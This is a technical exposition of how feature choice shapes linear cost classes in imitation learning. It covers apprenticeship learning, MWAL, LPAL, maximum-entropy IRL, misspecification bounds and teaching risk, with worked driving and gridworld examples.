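# Choosing features for linear cost functions in imitation learning

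## How imitation learning uses a class of cost functions

In imitation learning, a robot or computer program learns a skill from recordings of an expert performing it. Many methods assume that the expert's behaviour reflects a cost function, which scores every situation and action, with lower scores for better ones. The space of all such functions is enormous, so a designer usually narrows it by choosing a short list of measurements, called features or basis functions, and assuming that the cost is a weighted sum of them. In driving, the features might include the distance to the nearest car and whether the wheels have left the road. The learner then has to infer only the weights from the demonstrations. Two situations with the same value for every feature get the same cost whatever the weights, so the choice of features determines which preferences the learner can represent.

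People turn to demonstrations because cost functions are hard to write. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving as their example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and several other things, and Abbeel and Ng, though competent drivers, were not confident they could state the exact trade-off. The textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, gives the same motive and adds that an optimiser can exploit a badly written cost in ways nobody wanted. The methods below all assume that listing the things that matter is much easier than weighting them against each other.

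### States, policies and costs

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. At each time step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$ (the positions of the cars, say) and the agent takes an action $a_t$ (steer left). The environment then moves to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and running a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. Costs that arrive later usually count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies the cost once for every step of delay, so the expected cost of a policy is

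$$\eta^c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, c(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

In reinforcement learning, the designer supplies $c$, and the learner searches for a policy that makes this number small, either by trial and error or by planning. Much of the older literature uses reward functions, which are cost functions with the sign reversed, so its results carry over to costs.

In imitation learning, the learner is given trajectories from an expert policy $\pi_E$ instead of the cost function $c$. There are three main ways to use these trajectories.

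Behavioural cloning uses ordinary supervised learning to predict the expert's action from the state, and it needs no cost function. But small errors carry the agent into states unlike those in the training data, where it makes further errors. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (Ho, Gupta and Ermon, 2016) calls this problem cascading errors.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a cost function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal. Reinforcement learning on that cost then produces a policy. Because the cost ranks whole trajectories, single-step mistakes do not accumulate as they do in behavioural cloning. However, many cost functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a cost of zero everywhere fits any behaviour.

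Apprenticeship learning avoids this difficulty by looking for a policy that does at least as well as the expert under *every* cost function in a chosen class. If the class contains the true cost, the policy does at least as well as the expert under that cost, even though the learner never identifies it. Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that cloning leaves the policy undetermined in states the expert never visited, whereas an apprentice has to return from those states towards the expert's path, because straying raises its cost under some function in the class.

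### Adding up features

Let $\phi(s,a) = (\phi_1(s,a), \dots, \phi_k(s,a))$ be the vector of $k$ features for a state and action. A linear cost with weights $w$ is then $c_w(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$. The feature expectation of a policy is the expected discounted total of each feature when an agent follows the policy:

$$\phi(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \phi(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

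In a simple driving example, a single feature equals 1 whenever the car is too close to the one ahead and 0 otherwise, the discount factor is 0.9, and each trip lasts three steps. On half of its trips, a policy produces the values 1, 0, 1, for a discounted total of $1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81$. On the other half, it produces 0, 0, 1, for a total of 0.81. The feature expectation is the average of these totals, 1.31. With more features, the same calculation gives one number for each.

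These totals matter because expectation is linear. The weights come out of the sum, and the expected cost of a policy is simply

$$\eta^{c_w}(\pi) = w \cdot \phi(\pi).$$

Once the features are fixed, a policy's $k$ feature totals determine its cost under every possible weighting. Abbeel and Ng compute the expert's totals from the demonstrations by adding up the discounted features along each recorded trajectory and averaging over trajectories.

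A finer description of a policy is its occupancy measure $\rho_\pi(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times that the agent visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there. Its entries sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which makes it a probability distribution up to scale. Any expected cost, linear in some features or not, is a sum over it:

$$\eta^c(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, c(s,a).$$

The feature expectation is the same sum with $\phi$ in place of $c$, so it compresses the occupancy measure from one number per state-action pair to $k$ numbers. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, proved that each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one stationary policy (a policy whose choices depend only on the current state). Dividing $\rho(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ recovers that policy's action probabilities.

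They also treat the number of features as a sign of how much the learner is told in advance. If the cost is a weighted average of features and there is only one feature, the cost is known and the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning. With a separate indicator feature for every state-action pair, the feature expectation is the occupancy measure, and the learner starts with almost no information about which policies are better than others. Practical feature sets fall between these extremes.

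### The worst excess cost, and two classes

Write $\mathcal{C}$ for the chosen class of cost functions. Apprenticeship learning solves

$$\min_\pi \; \max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \; \big[\eta^c(\pi) - \eta^c(\pi_E)\big].$$

The inner maximization finds the cost function on which the learner does worst relative to the expert, and the outer minimization finds the policy that makes this worst-case gap as small as possible. If the result is zero or less, the learner matches or beats the expert on every cost function in the class. This guarantee does not extend to a true cost function outside $\mathcal{C}$. The formula does not specify $\mathcal{C}$, and the early literature settled on two choices.

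Abbeel and Ng used what later papers call the linear class: all weighted sums of the features whose weight vector has Euclidean length at most one. The weights can be positive or negative. Some bound on their length is necessary, because without one an adversary could multiply any small difference by an arbitrarily large weight. The bound costs little, since rescaling a cost function does not change which policies are best under it. With $\Delta = \phi(\pi) - \phi(\pi_E)$ for the gap between the two feature expectations, the objective becomes

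$$\max_{\|w\|_2 \le 1} \big[w \cdot \phi(\pi) - w \cdot \phi(\pi_E)\big] = \max_{\|w\|_2 \le 1} w \cdot \Delta$$

$$= \|\Delta\|_2 .$$

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that $w \cdot \Delta$ is at most the product of the lengths of $w$ and $\Delta$, with equality when $w$ points along $\Delta$. Minimising the worst excess over the linear class is therefore the same as minimising the Euclidean distance between the learner's and the expert's feature expectations, which is called feature expectation matching. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the learner's and the expert's expected costs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ under every cost function in the class.

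In 2007 Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, changed the condition on the weights: they must be non-negative and sum to one. Every cost in this convex class is a weighted average of the features. The objective becomes

$$\max_{w_i \ge 0,\; \sum_i w_i = 1} \; \sum_i w_i \Delta_i$$

$$= \max_i \Delta_i ,$$

because an average never exceeds its largest entry, and putting all the weight on that entry attains it. The learner now has to keep down its worst excess on any single feature.

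Suppose the three features measure closeness to other cars, time off the road, and time spent below the speed of the traffic. The expert's feature expectation is $(1.0,\ 0.4,\ 2.0)$ and the learner's is $(1.3,\ 0.8,\ 0.8)$, so the gap is $\Delta = (0.3,\ 0.4,\ -1.2)$. Under the linear class the objective is $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16 + 1.44} = 1.3$, and the weights that produce it are $\Delta / 1.3 \approx (0.23,\ 0.31,\ -0.92)$. Under the convex class the objective is 0.4, which comes from the off-road feature alone.

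Nearly all of the disagreement comes from the third feature, slowness, on which the learner has a much lower total than the expert. In the convex class, every feature is undesirable, so a lower total never counts against the learner. In the linear class it can, because that class allows for the possibility that the expert drove slowly on purpose and that slowness should have a negative cost.

The same point determines whether a learner can outperform the expert. Suppose another learner has totals $(0.7,\ 0.3,\ 1.5)$, lower than the expert's on all three features. Its convex objective is $-0.1$, so it beats the expert by at least 0.1 under every cost in the convex class. Its linear objective is about 0.59, because that objective penalizes any difference from the expert's totals. The linear objective is a distance, so it cannot go below zero, and the expert's own policy already scores zero.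 A learner that solves the linear problem exactly therefore matches the expert's total on every feature.

The advantage of the convex class depends on the designer choosing the correct sign for every feature. When a sign is in doubt, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. Doing this for all three features above raises the first learner's worst excess from 0.4 to 1.2 and the second learner's from $-0.1$ to 0.5. The method then loses its chance of improving on the expert and goes back to imitating it.

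### How the original algorithms solve it

Abbeel and Ng gave two closely related algorithms for the linear class. The simpler one, the projection method, keeps a current point in the space of feature expectations and drags it towards the expert's. In cost terms it runs as follows:

1. Start with any policy and take its feature expectation as the current point.
2. Subtract the expert's feature expectation from the current point. Use the difference as the weight vector, so that whatever the learner does too much of becomes expensive. Stop if its length is at most $\varepsilon$.
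3. Run reinforcement learning to find the best policy under those weights.
4. Draw the line through the current point and the new policy's feature expectation, move to the point on it nearest the expert's, and return to step 2.

The other version picks the weights in step 2 by solving the same optimisation problem as a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two sets of points by the widest margin. Both versions produce a collection of policies, which can be reduced to a single policy in two ways. The agent can draw a policy at random, with suitable probabilities, at the start of each trajectory and follow it throughout, which averages the policies' feature expectations. Alternatively, a person can inspect the policies and choose one. For both versions, the guarantee covers only how well the policy performs, not whether the algorithm recovers the expert's true weights.

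Their driving test shows that a linear class whose weights can take either sign can represent very different styles. One of the two authors drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" style that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that sought them out. All five styles used the same 15 features, of which five indicated the lane or verge the car was in and ten indicated the distance to the nearest car in its lane. Judged by eye, the learned controllers reproduced every style. The learned reward weight on collision was $-0.077$ for the nice style and $+0.234$ for the nasty one. The feature expectations matched less closely than the videos might suggest. In the nasty style, the demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the right lane and the learned driver 58%. The test also had no true reward for scoring the drivers, so it demonstrates imitation of style but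 cannot show that the learned drivers performed as well as the demonstrator.

Step 3 takes the most computation because it solves a complete reinforcement-learning problem in every round. Syed and Schapire reduced the number of rounds by treating the objective as a zero-sum game, in which one player picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights. Their algorithm, MWAL (multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning), starts with equal weights on all features. Each round, it finds the best policy for the current weights and compares that policy with the expert feature by feature. It then scales up the weights of the features on which the policy did badly, scales down the others, and normalizes the weights to sum to one. The final answer is an equal mixture of the policies from all the rounds. The number of rounds their proof requires grows with $\log k$, compared with $k \log k$ for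 the projection method.

The expert in one driving simulator experiment was deliberately terrible. It drove slowly, hit other cars 2.23 times a second and left the road 8 times a second. The projection method copied all of this behavior, while MWAL drove at medium speed without hitting other cars or leaving the road. MWAL drove the same way in another run with no expert, where the expert's totals were set to zero. The bad expert's demonstrations therefore seem to have contributed little or nothing, and the good driving came from the signs that the designers had built into the three features.

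Syed and colleagues removed the rounds altogether. Since the convex objective is a maximum over only $k$ numbers, and each of these is linear in the occupancy measure, the whole problem fits into one linear program. Its unknowns are the occupancy measure $\rho$ and a bound $B$:

$$\min_{\rho \ge 0,\; B} \; B \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\,\phi_i(s,a) - \phi_i(\pi_E) \le B \;\text{ for every } i,$$

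together with flow constraints. These require the discounted visits to each state to equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted inflow from other states, which ensures that some policy really can produce $\rho$. An off-the-shelf solver returns $\rho$, and normalising it state by state gives an ordinary stationary policy in place of a mixture. On a 48-by-48 grid with 2,304 features this algorithm, LPAL, took 11 seconds to get within 5% of the expert's value, where the faster of the standard MWAL variants took about 1,400.

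LPAL and MWAL have the same guarantee but can return policies of different quality. When the expert is optimal on one feature, no policy can bring the worst-case excess below zero. Every policy that is no worse than the expert on any feature is then a solution, and LPAL may return a mediocre one. Syed and colleagues tested this with an expert who drove fast but otherwise poorly, and scored policies by their reward under randomly drawn weights. The average reward was 8.25 for the expert, 8.84 for LPAL and 9.83 for MWAL.

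A linear program with a variable for every state-action pair can't be used for a robot with continuous sensors. Ho and colleagues kept the two cost classes but changed the optimiser. Their method finds the worst-case cost function for the current policy, which takes little computation with the two formulas above, then adjusts the policy slightly to reduce its cost under that function, and repeats. No round requires fully solving a reinforcement-learning problem, and they used the method to train neural-network policies on control tasks with more than 600 continuous observations. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) kept this alternating scheme but changed the cost class.

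### Maximum-entropy IRL

Feature matching leaves a loose end. Many different policies can share one feature expectation, and the objective has no reason to prefer any of them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled the matter with a principle from statistics: among all the probability distributions that satisfy the constraints, choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself to least beyond them. They applied it to whole paths. Among all distributions over paths whose expected feature totals equal the expert's, the one with maximum entropy has the form

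$$P(\zeta) = \frac{1}{Z(w)}\, e^{-w \cdot f_\zeta},$$

where $f_\zeta$ is the total of each feature along path $\zeta$ and $Z(w)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Paths of equal cost are equally likely, and the probability falls off exponentially as the cost rises. An expert who sometimes takes a slightly worse route is therefore no embarrassment to the model.

The maximum entropy method chooses the weights that make the demonstrated paths most probable. The gradient is the difference between the expert's feature totals and the model's, which Abbeel and Ng's method also tries to reduce. If the model's paths accumulate too much of a feature, that feature's weight goes up. At the optimum the totals match, so the performance guarantee of feature matching carries over. The method uses the same kind of features as before, and the cost is still linear in them, but it adds a single, well-defined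 distribution over behaviour.

Ziebart and colleagues tried this on 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, on a road network with more than 300,000 segments. They described each route by 22 totals, such as miles on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind. On 7,403 test trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for the route with the shortest expected travel time. The best rival IRL model reached 77.7%, which suggests that most of the improvement over the fastest route came from fitting weights to the features, and only about one percentage point from the entropy principle.

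The 2008 formula is exact only when the outcome of each action is certain, as it is when turning onto a road. When outcomes are random, the formula favours risky actions. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows why with an agent that can take a long, sure path to its goal or a shortcut that sometimes ends badly. The formula gives a high probability to the lucky shortcut because its payoff is high, as though the agent could accept a penalty in exchange for a good outcome. Maximising *causal* entropy fixes this, because it counts only the randomness in the agent's choice of action given what it can see at the time, not the randomness of the world. The feature expectations must still match, and the cost weights are the Lagrange multipliers on that constraint, which set how heavily the optimisation weights each feature's mismatch. The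 same fitting procedure can also be used with a non-linear cost, and Gleave and Toyer report that it seems to work well in practice, but the justification through feature matching then no longer applies.

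## What a fixed set of features can and cannot express

Imitation can mean performing as well as the expert under the true cost, or behaving as the expert does. A class of cost functions that contains the true cost guarantees matching performance but not, in general, matching behaviour. If the true cost lies outside the class, the performance guarantee no longer holds either, and how far the learner can fall short of the expert depends on what the features leave out.

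### Performance and behaviour

The performance guarantee does not require the apprentice to behave like the expert, and Syed and colleagues warn that the two policies can be very different. Counting dimensions shows how much freedom feature matching leaves. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, an occupancy measure has $|S||A|$ entries, and the flow constraints remove $|S|$ degrees of freedom, leaving $|S|(|A|-1)$. In one of Abbeel and Ng's tests, on a 128-by-128 grid with four actions and 64 features, the occupancy measures had 49,152 free dimensions and feature matching imposed 64 equations on them.

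Matching the expert's performance does ensure matching its behaviour when the expert's policy is the only optimal one for some cost function in the class. If the learner's worst excess cost over the class is zero, it incurs no more cost than the expert under that function. Its policy is therefore also optimal, so it must be the expert's policy, at least in the states the expert reaches. A learner can match the expert's performance without matching its behaviour when several policies tie for best, or when the expert makes mistakes, as the deliberately terrible driver in the previous section did.

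### Encoding the expert as a cost function

Ho and Ermon asked which policy comes out if someone runs IRL on the demonstrations and then runs reinforcement learning on the recovered cost. Their version of IRL uses causal entropy $H$ and adds a regulariser $\psi(c)$, a convex penalty that favours some cost functions over others. It picks

$$\tilde c \in \arg\max_c \; -\psi(c) + \min_\pi \big[-H(\pi) + \eta^c(\pi)\big] - \eta^c(\pi_E).$$

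This is a cost function under which the expert does well compared with the best possible policy. Reinforcement learning then minimises $-H(\pi) + \eta^{\tilde c}(\pi)$ over policies $\pi$.

Expected costs are sums over occupancy measures, so both stages work on a single expression:

$$L(\rho, c) = -H(\rho) - \psi(c) + \sum_{s,a} \big(\rho(s,a) - \rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\big)\, c(s,a).$$

IRL chooses the $c$ that maximises the minimum of $L$ over $\rho$. Reinforcement learning holds that $c$ fixed and finds the minimising $\rho$. Because $L$ is concave in $c$ and strictly convex in $\rho$, and the occupancy measures form a compact convex set, a minimax theorem allows the maximum and minimum to trade places. The recovered cost and the resulting policy are the two coordinates of a saddle point, and strict convexity leaves only one policy that fits. Maximising over $c$ first then gives

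$$\mathrm{RL}\circ\mathrm{IRL}_\psi(\pi_E) = \arg\min_\pi \; -H(\pi) + \psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_{\pi_E}),$$

where $\psi^*(x) = \sup_c\, [x \cdot c - \psi(c)]$ is the convex conjugate of $\psi$. The cost function has dropped out of the final problem. What remains is a convex measure of the distance between two occupancy measures, and the regulariser determines which differences count.

If $\psi$ is constant, all cost functions are equally available. For any mismatch at all, some cost function makes the penalty as large as one likes, so $\psi^*$ is infinite unless the occupancy measures are equal, and the learner reproduces the expert exactly. Now let $\psi$ be zero for cost functions in a class $\mathcal{C}$ and infinite for all others. The conjugate becomes

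$$\psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_{\pi_E}) = \max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \big[\eta^c(\pi) - \eta^c(\pi_E)\big],$$

which is the worst excess cost that apprenticeship learning minimises. Apprenticeship learning with an entropy bonus is therefore the same thing as IRL confined to $\mathcal{C}$, followed by reinforcement learning.

When $\mathcal{C}$ is too small, the learner can lose information about the expert's behaviour, because it learns from the demonstrations only through one cost function in $\mathcal{C}$. Ho and Ermon describe this as encoding the expert as a cost function, from which reinforcement learning has to decode a policy. If every function in $\mathcal{C}$ gives two behaviours the same cost, reinforcement learning cannot tell them apart.

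Suppose a driver chooses among three routes. Routes A and B are each one mile long, route C is two miles long, and route A passes a school. The driver takes B on 90% of trips, C on 10%, and never takes A. If the only feature is length, the learner matches the driver's average of 1.1 miles. The highest-entropy policy with that average takes A on 45% of trips, B on 45% and C on 10%, so the learner matches the average length exactly but passes the school on nearly half its trips.

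More demonstrations would not help. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that with unlimited data, entropy-regularised IRL over a reward class is equivalent to maximum likelihood over the policies that the class can produce, which means it picks whichever of those policies makes the demonstrations most probable. They measure the remaining mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the expert's trajectories, of the logarithm of the expert's probability divided by the learner's. In the route example the smallest achievable divergence is $0.9 \ln 2 \approx 0.62$. Adding a feature for the school would allow it to come arbitrarily close to zero. For linear classes, they show that the learner's excess over this minimum shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ with $n$ demonstrations, even when the class is misspecified.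 In the example, the learner therefore converges quickly to a policy that passes the school 45% of the time.

Ho and Ermon write that restrictive classes generally fail to recover expert-like policies unless someone designs the basis functions very carefully, and that there is no guarantee unless the class contains the true cost. They do not show that the learner must fail. Features that happen to correlate with the missing one can partly stand in for it. If the route past the school were 1.5 miles long instead of one, length alone would cut the learner's use of it from 45% to about 15%. In *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020) similarly write only that information about the expert can be lost when the true cost is outside the class, and that this partially explains why the older algorithms sometimes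 imitate badly.

Ho and Ermon's remedy was a regulariser that permits any negative-valued cost function. Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021) kept the fixed features in *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*. They argue that in practice the true cost usually depends on a few key properties, and that each feature may be an arbitrarily complex non-linear function, even one learned from raw observations. They are right about the features, since linearity restricts only how they combine. Their claim about the true cost is an assumption, and Abbeel and Ng, whom they cite for it, also assumed it.

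### When the true cost is nearly linear

A class can also miss the true cost by a little. Write the true cost as $c(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a) + r(s,a)$, where the residual $r$ is never larger than $e$ in absolute value. With $\Delta$ again standing for the gap in feature expectations,

$$\eta^c(\pi) - \eta^c(\pi_E) = w \cdot \Delta + \sum_{s,a} \big(\rho_\pi(s,a) - \rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\big)\, r(s,a)$$

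$$\le\; w \cdot \Delta + \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

The last step holds because each policy's discounted sum of residuals is at most $e/(1-\gamma)$ in absolute value. In the worst case, the residual is $+e$ at every step for the learner and $-e$ at every step for the expert.

Abbeel and Ng covered this case in two sentences, saying that performance degrades gracefully and that the learner does worse than the expert by no more than $O(\|\varepsilon\|_\infty)$, meaning some constant times the largest residual. That is correct, but the constant contains the factor $2/(1-\gamma)$, which is 200 at the discount factor of 0.99 that they used on their grids. Syed and Schapire included the factor explicitly, with a term $2\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$ in their error bound, where $\varepsilon_R$ is the largest residual under the best available weights. The factor is less alarming than it looks, because total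 costs also grow with the horizon. If costs lie between 0 and 1, the total costs of two policies can differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the residual accounts for at most a fraction $2\varepsilon_R$ of the possible range.

Suppose the true cost is 1 when a car is both close to the one ahead and moving fast, and 0 otherwise, while two features record closeness and speed separately. The best weighted sum, plus a constant (which doesn't change how policies compare), gives 0.75 when both hold, 0.25 when only one does, and $-0.25$ when neither does. Every residual has size 0.25, so $e = 0.25$ and the bound is half the possible range. Adding the product of the two features as a third feature removes the error.

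Suppose the true cost is 1 for hitting a pedestrian and 0 otherwise, and no feature relates to pedestrians. The best fit is a constant 0.5, the residual is 0.5 everywhere, and the bound covers the entire range. The residual bound is therefore useful when the features fit slightly badly, but not when a feature that matters is missing. The exact expression above it can still be small in that case, because residuals only matter in places that the learner and the expert visit at different rates.

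### Blind directions and teaching risk

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, took on missing features directly. They work with rewards, so higher is better, and they assume that the true reward is $w^* \cdot \phi(s)$ with a weight vector of length one. The learner measures $A\phi(s)$ instead, where $A$ is a matrix. In the simplest case $A$ keeps some of the true features and drops the rest, though it can also blend them. A blind direction is a vector $v$ with $Av = 0$: if the true features change along $v$, none of the learner's measurements move. The teaching risk is

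$$\tau(A; w^*) = \max_{Av = 0,\; \|v\| \le 1} w^* \cdot v,$$

which is the length of the part of $w^*$ that lies in the blind directions. A risk of 0 means that the learner's measurements omit nothing relevant to the reward, and a risk of 1 means that they omit all of it.

Their Theorem 1 turns this number into a bound on performance. Let the learner match the expert's measured totals to within $\varepsilon$, so that $\|A\Delta\| < \varepsilon$. Then

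$$|w^* \cdot \Delta| < \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma(A)} + \tau(A; w^*)\, D.$$

Here $D$ is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, and $\sigma(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ stretches a vector that has no blind part. The proof splits $\Delta$ into a visible part and a blind part. The visible part must be shorter than $\varepsilon/\sigma(A)$, or the learner would have measured a larger mismatch. Because the true weights have length one, the difference in reward from this part is no larger than its length. The blind part may be as long as $D$, but the difference in reward from it is at most a fraction $\tau$ of its length. Better imitation reduces the visible term but does not change the blind one.

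They illustrate the problem with a corridor of five cells, whose rewards from left to right are in the proportions $-1, -0.5, 0, 0.5, 1$. The agent starts in a random cell and must step left or right on every move. The best policy heads right and then shuttles between cells 4 and 5. If the learner measures only visits to the centre cell, it cannot distinguish this policy from its mirror image, which heads left and shuttles between cells 1 and 2. At a discount factor of 0.9, both policies make 0.54 expected discounted visits to the centre. With the weights unnormalised, so that the rewards equal the values above, the right-hand policy earns 6.2 and the left-hand one earns $-6.2$. A learner that matches the demonstrations perfectly on this feature could end up with either policy.

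Haug and colleagues conclude from this that a teacher who knows about this blindness can protect the learner by demonstrating a policy worse than the best one. If the teacher shuttles between cells 3 and 4, the only other deterministic policy with the same centre total shuttles between cells 2 and 3. The two policies earn rewards of 2.1 and $-2.1$, so the worst outcome is much milder.

The squared weights add up to 2.5, and the risk is the square root of the share from unmeasured cells.

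| Cells measured | Squared weight left out | Teaching risk | Lowest reward after a perfect match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 of 2.5 | 1 | $-6.2$ |
| 3 and 5 | 1.5 of 2.5 | 0.77 | 6.2 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 0.5 of 2.5 | 0.45 | 6.2 |

The last column reaches its best possible value as soon as the learner measures cell 5, although the risk is still 0.77. Only the expert's policy reaches the highest total for cell 5, so a learner that matches this total must behave as the expert does. The true reward is still outside the learner's class, but the class contains a different reward, "visit cell 5", that leads to the same behaviour.

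This is hard to reconcile with the paper's Proposition 1, under which a teaching risk above zero makes a truly optimal policy suboptimal for every reward function the learner can form from its features. When the learner measures only the centre of the corridor, the proposition holds except for a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all policies equal and so doesn't help the learner choose one. Rewarding the centre makes the learner stay there, and penalising it makes the learner avoid crossing, so neither produces the best policy. If the learner also measures cell 5, the proposition's conclusion is false.

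Proposition 1 assumes that the set of achievable feature expectations has an interior and a smooth boundary, an assumption Haug and colleagues describe as technical. On a smooth boundary, each point is optimal for exactly one direction of the weights, so leaving out even a small part of the true weights shifts the optimum to another point. But a problem with finitely many states and actions, like the corridor, produces a set with flat faces and corners, and a corner stays optimal over a range of weights. Proposition 1 therefore applies to problems where the best trade-off shifts smoothly as the weights change, not to all problems with missing features.

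Their Theorem 2 survives without the smoothness. It says that for *some* reward built from the learner's features, the truly optimal policy falls short of the best by at most

$$D\,\|A\|\,\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{1-\tau^2}},$$

where $\|A\|$ is the largest factor by which $A$ stretches any vector. The final fraction is 0.5 at a risk of 0.45 and 1.22 at a risk of 0.77, and it grows without limit as the risk approaches 1.

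To see how teaching risk relates to performance, Haug and colleagues divided a 20-by-20 grid into 100 blocks of four cells, with one feature for each block and random reward weights. For every number of measurements from 1 to 100, they drew five random matrices $A$, and each learner used Abbeel and Ng's projection method to match an optimal teacher. Learners with a lower teaching risk had a narrower spread of performance, as the theory suggests. But many learners with a fairly high risk also did well and varied little, and Haug and colleagues call their bound "overly conservative". The task was easier with weaker discounting, because a patient agent only has to know where *some* reward is, even a distant one, whereas an impatient agent needs to find the nearest.

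The grids offer only limited reassurance. Their random matrix blends all 100 features into each measurement, so the measurements retain a little information about every block. But if a car cannot detect pedestrians, none of its measurements contain information about them.

The harm from a wrong weight depends on which feature it belongs to as well as on the size of the error, because the error does harm only if the available policies differ on that feature. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) includes a test in a continuous problem where one agent estimates another's reward. The experimenters fixed the weights of three features at 1 when the true values were 8, 3 and 8. This barely affected the score, which was about $-130$, compared with about $-131$ for runs that had two or five superfluous features instead. The experimenters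 had chosen the three features that the data exercised least, and their method already suppresses such directions.

### Signs and units

The convex class can be misspecified even when no feature is missing. Its weights are never negative, so a situation that is at least as bad on every feature must cost at least as much. Syed and colleagues regard this as prior knowledge that the designer passes to the learner through the features. If the designer gets a feature's sign wrong, the true cost falls outside the class.

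The second learner in the earlier driving example had lower totals than the expert for closeness, time off the road and slowness. Its gap was $\Delta = (-0.3,\ -0.1,\ -0.5)$, so it beat the expert by at least 0.1 under every cost in the convex class. But if the road was icy and the expert drove slowly on purpose, the true weights might be $(0.2,\ 0.2,\ -0.6)$. The learner's excess cost would then be $-0.06 - 0.02 + 0.30 = 0.22$, which means it did worse than the expert. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, because the negative weight on slowness puts the true cost outside the convex class.

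Adding the negative of every feature prevents this. Syed and Schapire also add a feature that is always zero, which makes $2k+1$ features in all. Any weighted sum of the original features whose absolute weights add up to at most one is then a weighted average of the longer list, with any leftover weight placed on the zero feature, so the representation error cannot increase. However, the guaranteed improvement on the expert disappears, because the larger of $\Delta_i$ and $-\Delta_i$ is $|\Delta_i|$ and the objective becomes the largest absolute mismatch, which cannot go below zero.

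Flipping a feature's sign does not affect the linear class, but changing its unit can. Suppose one policy has the gap $(0.3,\ 0.4,\ -1.2)$ from the expert and another has $(0.6,\ 0.6,\ 0.2)$. Their Euclidean lengths are 1.30 and 0.87, so the second policy is the better match. Recording slowness in a unit ten times as large divides the third entry by ten. The lengths become 0.51 and 0.85, which makes the first policy the better match even though neither the policies nor the expert has changed.

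Rescaling the feature changes the class of allowed cost functions. A weight of at most 1 on the rescaled feature amounts to a weight of at most 0.1 on the original, so the worst-case cost can no longer penalize slowness as heavily. The features still span the same cost functions, but the limit on the length of the weight vector allows a different subset of them. This matters only when no policy can match the expert exactly, for instance because a few noisy demonstrations produce feature totals that no policy could achieve. If some policy does match exactly, the distance is zero at any scale. The convex class has a similar weakness, since shrinking a feature also shrinks its excess relative to the others.

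In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, Neu and Szepesvári (2012) argue that Abbeel and Ng's method relies unrealistically on precise knowledge of the features, including their correct scales. This is one of their main criticisms of the method. Their alternative also adjusts the parameters of a reward function, but it judges the result by how closely the optimal policy's action probabilities match the expert's in the states the expert visited. It follows the natural gradient, which measures step size by the change in the policy instead of the change in the weights. With very small steps, the path through the space of policies is therefore the same whichever units the designer chose for the features. In two artificial test problems, they found the method more reliable and efficient than some earlier ones. It reduces the harm from a badly scaled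 feature but can't supply a missing one.

Multiplying one of the learner's measurements by a non-zero number, as a change of units does, does not change the learner's blind directions, so the teaching risk in Theorem 1 stays the same. It can change the factor $\sigma(A)$ in the theorem's other term, and therefore how accurate the learner must be on what it does measure.

### One feature for every state

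A designer can make sure that nothing is missing by giving every state its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. Any cost that depends only on the state is then a weighted sum of features. Abbeel and Ng note that one feature per state-action pair does the same for costs that also depend on the action. The residual and the teaching risk are then both zero, and the designer hasn't had to judge what matters.

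With one feature per state, evidence about one state carries no information about any other. On Abbeel and Ng's 128-by-128 grid, each of the 64 original features covered a region of 256 cells, so a visit to one cell was evidence about all 256. With a feature per cell, a 100-step demonstration touches at most 101 of the 16,384 cells, or about 0.6%, and the recorded total for every other cell is zero. Under the linear objective, the worst-case weights point along the difference between the learner's totals and the expert's, so any cell that the learner enters and the expert did not visit gets a high cost, whether it is a hazard or a good path.

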